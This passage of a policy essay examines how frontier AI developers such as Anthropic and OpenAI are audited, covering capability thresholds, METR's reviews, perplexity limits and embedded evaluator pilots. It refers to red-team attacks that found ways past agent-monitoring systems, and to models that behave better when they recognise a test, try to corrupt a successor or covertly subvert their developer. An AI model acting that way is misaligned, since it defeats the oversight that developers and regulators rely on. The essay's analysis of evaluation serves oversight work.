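A documented protection can also fail in use. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). As a result, it revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An auditor who only checked that Anthropic had classifiers would have missed the gap, however precise the threshold was.

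Some goals for safeguards are easier to test. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal complete in October. An auditor could examine both sets of findings. But the test was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", so someone still has to decide how many minor jailbreaks equal a serious one. Anthropic itself set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. Outperforming the bounty participants also doesn't prove that the filters would stop a state's attackers.

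### Saturated benchmarks

A developer can most easily show that a model is below a threshold when the model is bad at something the dangerous ability requires. For example, a model that cannot correct simple mistakes in a laboratory procedure can't guide a novice through the whole process. The developer can then release the model without having to prove much about safeguards.

This argument no longer holds once the model passes the test. A high score removes the evidence that the model is below the threshold, but it does not show that the model has crossed it, since the test may cover only three steps out of ten. The benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is then saturated, and further improvement hardly shows in the scores.

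The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. The best score was 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. GPT-4.1 scored only slightly higher in 2025, at 90.2%. A model can hardly get above about 93% without cheating, because roughly 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Two models that score 92% and 93% could therefore differ greatly in ability, and an auditor could not tell from the scores alone.

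Developers have begun to rely on softer evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would automate research, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

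By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, and ai.rud.is notes that the company kept its risk rating at "low" with less conviction. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported from METR's evaluations of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

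Harder tests help for a while, but they take time to write, and someone has to measure how well people do on them. If no available test is hard enough to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer can assume that it has and apply the safeguards, as Anthropic did in 2025. This cautious choice spares the auditor a difficult judgement about the model's ability, but the whole audit then depends on the safeguards, where the standards are vaguest.

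### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research contains a number, so it is a good test of how much a number helps. A company whose models speed up their own development could pass several other thresholds quickly, before anyone had built the safeguards. The threshold covers full replacement of Anthropic's researchers, and also a doubling in the pace of AI progress that the company can "observe or expect". For the doubling to count, it must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

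Anthropic defines a doubled pace of progress as making as much progress in one year as one would expect in two years at the earlier pace. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so a doubled pace must bring that in one year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient (3 × 3 × 3), which means algorithmic progress must run three times as fast as normal.

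Researchers need an even larger boost, because they also depend on computing power to run experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so that algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times on average. METR gave the polls little weight, and an auditor should too, because the same answer would imply a very different pace of progress under a different assumption about the role of experiments.

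In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, though it called it "plausible" that the factor exceeded two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

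Anthropic's wording was literally correct, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the measurement is nowhere near precise enough to separate the two numbers. A reader of the public version would have thought the company further from its threshold than it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in July, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

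METR then estimated the acceleration itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures, and the table lists them beside each part of the threshold.

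| Part of the threshold | METR's evidence | What an auditor would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the earlier pace | 1.9 times on the index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8; between 1.1 and 2.9 under other methods | Which method to use, and whether the index reflects overall ability |
| Compared with the fastest extended progress without much help from AI | The earlier period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic; with all developers' models, the estimate is 1.4 | Which period and which models form the baseline |
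| Plausibly due in substantial part to automation | Perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, a subjective estimate | Very little, if the estimate is even roughly right |
| Likely to lead to further acceleration | Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models | Whether to believe a forecast |

The estimate in the first row doesn't settle whether the true figure exceeds 2. Treating the interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1.9, gives a roughly 40% chance that it does. That calculation covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. EconoTimes reports that the estimate could also be too high because Anthropic's earlier growth was slow and because its newer models may fit the benchmarks better than they fit real work.

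The choice of baseline matters just as much. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year on average and now rises by 19, the pace is 1.9 times the old average. If the fastest sustained stretch before AI contributed much was 12 points a year, the pace is about 1.6 times that rate. The threshold in Anthropic's policy requires a doubling against both. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the same public report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

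On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the company had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner explains that the statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

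The word "expect" makes the threshold safer, but it also makes it harder to audit. Benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof may act too late. Anthropic stated in the same filing that it had identified a past acceleration only after it happened. But it did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. An auditor could check that Anthropic had made a forecast, and perhaps whether the forecast followed from its data, but not yet whether the forecast was right.

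A developer could reduce this problem by recording forecasts that someone can score later, such as a 70% chance that the index will rise by at least a stated amount before June. One forecast would prove little, but after a dozen, an auditor could see whether the company tends to expect too much or too little.

Anthropic declared that it had crossed the threshold despite uncertainty, even though the declaration brings extra work and scrutiny. The policy now calls for ambitious security research, complete logs of critical AI development, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. An auditor can establish whether the logs exist. But deciding whether they capture everything critical, or whether the security research is ambitious enough, takes the same kind of judgement as deciding whether a platform's mitigation is effective.

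Meeting the threshold also did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy commits it to delaying models only in particular situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but the policy had left that decision to the company.

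### Pacing AI by how well it predicts text

OpenAI proposed a simpler measure on the same day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman proposed perplexity as the measure, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

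Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the score depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. If the model always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were picking at random from four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

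An auditor with access to the model and a secret collection of new text could calculate perplexity quickly and repeat the calculation later, without recruiting novices or interpreting "significantly". Perplexity is also less prone to saturation than an exam, because a model can keep getting slightly better at predicting difficult text long after it has answered every question in a benchmark. Companies could agree on limits in advance, which would make it harder for any of them to change the limit for its own convenience.

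The companies would need to agree on the details of even this calculation, because they affect the result. Suppose two models read the same passage. The first splits it into 250 tokens with an average −ln p of 2.0, and the second splits it into 200 tokens with an average of 2.4. The first has the lower perplexity, about 7.4 against 11.0, but the second predicts the whole passage slightly better, because its total −ln p is 480 and the first model's is 500. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem. The companies would still have to agree on the text, because a model's score on computer code may be a poor measure of its knowledge of biology.

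Jared Kaplan, another co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

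The first objection is hard to dispute. A model's perplexity is the same whether it answers immediately or works for a day with a search engine and hundreds of copies of itself, although it can achieve far more the second way. Perplexity also does not distinguish between abilities, so two models could predict text equally well even if only one had learned enough virology to help a novice.

Unlike most test takers, a developer close to a limit would want a lower score. It could get one by leaving some of the relevant kind of text out of the training data, and would lose little of the ability it cared about. Keeping the test passages secret stops a developer from training on them to raise its score, but does much less to stop it from lowering its score on purpose. An auditor would have to inspect the training process as well as run the test.

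The third objection is that a definite number could redirect development towards abilities it does not measure. Most of the improvement in text prediction comes from the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. If a limit restricted only the first stage, companies would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

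These objections count against perplexity as the only measure, but an auditor could still use it to spot a sudden change in the pace of progress and then order more specific tests. A precise perplexity score would not help with the second half of OpenAI's proposal, however. After confirming that a model had reached an agreed limit of, say, 3.0, the auditor would still have to decide whether the company's safeguards were "adequate".

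## Would a definite threshold make up for weak incentives, methods or access?

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that a definite threshold cannot make up for weak incentives. Plants there had to meet a legal limit on pollution, so an auditor only had to measure a plant's emissions and compare them with the limit. Auditors still misreported the results, and false reports became much rarer only when researchers changed how auditors were hired, paid and checked.

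### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied environmental audits of industrial plants for two years. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly, as very large platforms do under the DSA. A control group of plants kept this system. For the other plants, Duflo and colleagues changed three things at once:

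- **Random assignment:** plants no longer chose their auditors.
- **Central payment:** the auditors' fees came from a common pool of money.
- **Back-checks:** the auditors' own reports were subject to random audits.

Under the ordinary system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. Auditors under the new rules reported more truthfully, and the share of plants they falsely passed fell sharply. In a summary for managers, Harvard Business School puts the difference in false reports at 80%. The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false clean report.

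The false readings probably clustered just under the limit because an auditor who invents a figure needs one that passes, and a slightly low figure looks more believable than a very low one. But if emissions vary smoothly from plant to plant, about as many readings should fall just above the limit as just below it, so a regulator can spot the suspicious cluster without visiting a plant.

The numerical limit in Gujarat was therefore useful mainly for checking the auditors, because a second person could measure the same plant and show that the first reading was wrong. Nobody could check EY's finding that Google had assessed YouTube's risks "diligently" in this way, because a second auditor who disagreed would only be offering another opinion.

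### How far the Gujarat results carry over

The researchers changed three things together, so the headline results do not show how much each contributed. A government that introduced central payment of auditors but still let companies choose them could not count on the same improvement.

Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers, but nobody has shown that the DSA's auditors did. The DSA audits were weak mostly because auditors relied on documents and left hard questions unanswered. Paying accounting firms from a central fund might make them bolder, but it would not give them the skills to test a recommender system.

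Back-checks would also be harder to organise for frontier models, because there are so few audits. Suppose an auditor falsifies 20 readings and inspectors recheck a random 10% of all readings. The inspectors have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of rechecking at least one false reading. But if an evaluator writes one report a year on one developer, inspectors working at the same rate have only a 10% chance of rechecking it. They would have to recheck nearly every report, and each time they would need the same access to the developer's secrets as the first team.

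Randomly assigning auditors has a similar problem. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and they specialise. Random assignment might send experts on biological weapons to judge whether a company could detect sabotage of its research by a model.

Frontier developers have a comparable reason to report figures just below a limit. Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2", when one indicator implied 1.97, is a possible example, but a single figure can't show that results cluster below a limit. The 1.97 became public because METR read the private report, which served roughly the same purpose as a back-check.

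### When a developer must bring in outsiders

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. A developer is exempt if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It is also exempt if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any.

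Article 37 of the DSA has no such exceptions. The Code's exceptions are understandable, since the same evaluators are in demand at every company and some new models are minor updates. But the developer makes the initial judgement about whether its new model is similarly safe and whether applicants are "adequately qualified". A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could set demanding qualifications and report that nobody met them, though it would have to defend that to the Commission.

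The Commission can also evaluate models itself. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to use Article 92 of the AI Act to do this when a developer has not supplied enough information to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. If it finds a problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

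This power is the closest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks, because the developer neither chooses nor pays the people who do the testing. It also resembles the Commission's test purchases from Temu. The main difference is that the Act sets no schedule for using it. Plant operators in Gujarat knew that a random check could come at any time, whereas a developer may reasonably expect the Commission to act only after something has gone wrong.

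The Commission would also draw on the same small group of specialists. METR has a contract to help the Commission's AI Office with methods for assessing loss of control over AI, so the Commission would have to look elsewhere for advice if it wanted to check METR's work on that subject.

### METR's review of misalignment risk at Anthropic

METR's work also offers evidence on what an outside evaluator can say without a definite threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of serious harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is notes. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is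 "very unlikely". Terms such as "low" and "very unlikely" are about as open-ended as "diligently".

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion in October. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because Anthropic's models had limited capabilities. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

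A reader learns much more from this than from EY's "positive with comments" for YouTube. If the risk is low because the models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the reassurance will no longer hold as the models improve, and a reader could not have learned that from a verdict of "low risk: confirmed".

The structure of Anthropic's argument helps explain METR's caution. Anthropic supports its "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. Suppose each line has a 30% chance of missing a misaligned model. If they fail independently, the chance that all four miss it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But if all four depend on the model not realising it is being tested, they could fail together, and the chance could be close to 30%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than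 it believes. A definite threshold would not show how independent the four lines are.

METR reached its view without better testing. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. EY had likewise relied mainly on company documents when it examined YouTube's risk assessment. The largest difference was that METR explained how little such documents could establish.

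METR was candid even though its formal position was weaker than a DSA auditor's. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made only minor changes, which did not affect its conclusions. This is encouraging, but a right of veto makes the published record hard to interpret, because outsiders see only the reviews that a company allowed.

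METR may have been candid because it does not depend on fees from AI companies. It has never accepted funding from them and does not take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Another possible reason is that it did not have to reduce its view to "positive" or "negative". One review cannot show how much each reason mattered, but the second would be easy to copy. Whatever verdict they gave, DSA auditors could already have explained in plain words how much they could conclude from their evidence on a risk assessment.

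### Who selects, pays and redacts

Developers have since offered some evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially.

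Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can no longer veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

Those redactions can be extensive. To assess how fast Anthropic's models were improving, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, but readers cannot check any reasoning that relied on that material.

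OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The nonprofit Transluce gives the fullest account of the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine selected OpenAI models and the company's internal tests for problems such as deception. The table compares Transluce's and METR's terms with those of a DSA audit.

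| Question | DSA audit under Article 37 | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | The company | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each member of staff |
| Who pays? | The company | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies tokens and equipment | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| What can the evaluator see? | By law, all relevant data and premises | By agreement, much of what employees see | An agreed selection; OpenAI decides on further requests |
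| What can the company keep from the public? | Confidential information and details that could cause harm | Certain sensitive findings | Non-public information, and any results on internal-only models |

METR and Transluce have no fee to lose if they criticise the developers that host them, which is a clear improvement on Article 37. But they can lose access, which may matter just as much to an organisation that exists to study frontier models. X replaced FTI after a critical audit, but the DSA obliges a platform to hire another auditor. A developer could more easily end a voluntary pilot altogether.

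In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes a harsher criticism. Accountants generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR's staff would probably fail such a test at Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

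The point about authority is hard to answer while access depends on Anthropic's permission. The point about friendships is fair too, but the DSA audits show that a firm can meet formal independence rules and still have strong reasons to please a client. METR's review of misalignment was also more critical than nearly all of the first-round DSA audits' conclusions on systemic risk. Friendships might still influence which questions METR thinks to ask, and a reader could not detect that from its reports.

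Access is worse at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to that. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that the assessors' remits are narrow, that assessors may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The restriction on talking to staff matters because those conversations help evaluators discover what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

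Apollo Research also agreed not to publish anything it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee who knows of a problem may be unable to get it into the report. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

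The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter more than any redaction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. A misaligned model might try to corrupt its successor. Transluce could therefore be barred from publishing its most important result.

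Regulators receive the full version of a DSA audit, whereas Transluce's full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance and cannot fine the company.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but less sense for evidence that a model deceives its users, because people would keep relying on the model in the meantime. The DSA at least sets a three-month deadline for publishing an audit.

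The new evaluators have better terms than the DSA's auditors on one point. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. EY, by contrast, passed YouTube's ad database despite missing evidence.

The four OpenAI pilots also differ in how independent they are. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like contracting. Such work can make models safer, but it is more a service to the developer than an audit for the public.

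### Testing the model instead of the paperwork

Specialist evaluators already differ from accounting firms in the way that matters most for the 2024 audits, because they often test the system itself. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Updates* list further examples from 2026:

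- In March, a METR employee completed three weeks of attacks on some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.
- In June and September, METR published summaries of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release.
- In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system, and had also found new vulnerabilities.

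An auditor using the methods of the 2024 audits would have confirmed that the monitoring systems existed, that managers had approved them and that somebody reviewed the alerts. The attackers found out whether a misbehaving agent could get past the monitoring. They didn't need an agreed threshold, because a new way around a monitor is useful to know about even if nobody has decided how secure the monitor must be.

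Developers do not always dictate the method either. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company commissions outside teams to apply their own methods to early versions of its models. For GPT-5, their tests covered areas such as deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. In the new pilot, METR will choose its own priorities when it looks for misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI chose the training run METR will study, which is the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

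These evaluators also face a problem that an auditor checking invoices does not, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation affected their behaviour. A model may therefore pass only because it noticed the test.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and because companies rarely make structured safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute. This is the vague-duties explanation again. Cotra writes in a personal capacity but works at METR, and so has good professional reason to believe in evaluation.

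Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and evaluators try to refute them. One of the four claims in Apollo's OpenAI pilot is that models have not attempted "subversion" (covert action against their developer's intentions) during internal use. This is much more definite than "low risk" because a single clear case would refute it.

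Confirming the claim is far harder. Suppose Apollo reads 10,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and finds no attempt. It could then be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If OpenAI's models carried out 100 million tasks in the period, that result would be consistent with up to about 30,000 attempts. Apollo could narrow this by searching for suspicious records instead of sampling at random, but only if it knows what subversion looks like and has access to the right records. A definite claim gives an evaluator something meaningful to test, but how much the evaluator can establish depends on its access.

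### What a better standard alone would gain

The earlier model of a missed breach multiplies the chances for testing, the standard and the auditor's willingness to report a breach. It shows why specialists might benefit more from clear thresholds than accounting firms would. The numbers are again invented. The Gujarat row represents an auditor who can easily measure emissions against a perfectly clear limit but rarely reports a violation.

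| | Testing | Standard | Auditor says so | Breach reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm, vague standard | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.5% |
| Accounting firm, clearer standard | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.5% |
| Gujarat auditor whom the plant pays | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Specialist evaluator, vague standard | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 14.7% |
| Specialist evaluator, clearer standard | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 44.1% |

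The same improvement in the standard adds 9 percentage points for the accounting firm and more than 29 for the specialist. Even a perfect standard would bring the accounting firm only to 15%, because the firm would still test too little and often fail to report what it finds. A clearer limit would not help the Gujarat auditor.

For frontier models, the last factor must also include what the developer lets the evaluator publish. If redactions and publication bans kept half of the reported breaches out of the public version, the specialist's 44% would fall to 22% for outside readers. The board or regulator that received the full report would still see 44%, and the loss would matter less if that board or regulator could force the developer to act.

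### ChatGPT's first DSA audit

OpenAI will soon face both kinds of scrutiny. It has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the duties that come with ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). In the first round, platforms had about 15 months from the start of their duties in late August 2023 to publish their audits, until late November 2024. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would be complete around the end of 2027, and OpenAI would have to publish it by about the end of March 2028.

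OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search function, and it is less certain how far the audit will reach into the rest of the chatbot. Vermeulen and Lemoine call ChatGPT a hybrid service because people often use it without searching the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess under Article 34. Even if the chat function is not treated this way, they argue, the assessment must consider how the underlying model selects, ranks and cites sources, because this affects what people learn about elections or health and which publishers they visit.

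Some of the duties will be easy to check. OpenAI has announced that companies will be able to advertise in ChatGPT across Europe, so the company will need a public database of ads, and an auditor can see whether ads are missing from it. The risk duties will be as open-ended as they were for YouTube. An auditor could ask ChatGPT the same questions about an election hundreds of times in several languages and count the false answers, but the DSA does not specify how many are too many.

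The DSA auditor will have a legal right to demand all relevant data, while Transluce has to ask OpenAI and accept its answer. But OpenAI will choose and pay that auditor, and most of the firms that do this work have little experience testing frontier models. The DSA allows such a firm to hire specialists as subcontractors, which would combine their methods with its right of access. Even then, the audit would not cover whether OpenAI's models had crossed a capability threshold for biological weapons or AI research, because those thresholds come from OpenAI's own framework and the AI Act's Code, not the DSA.
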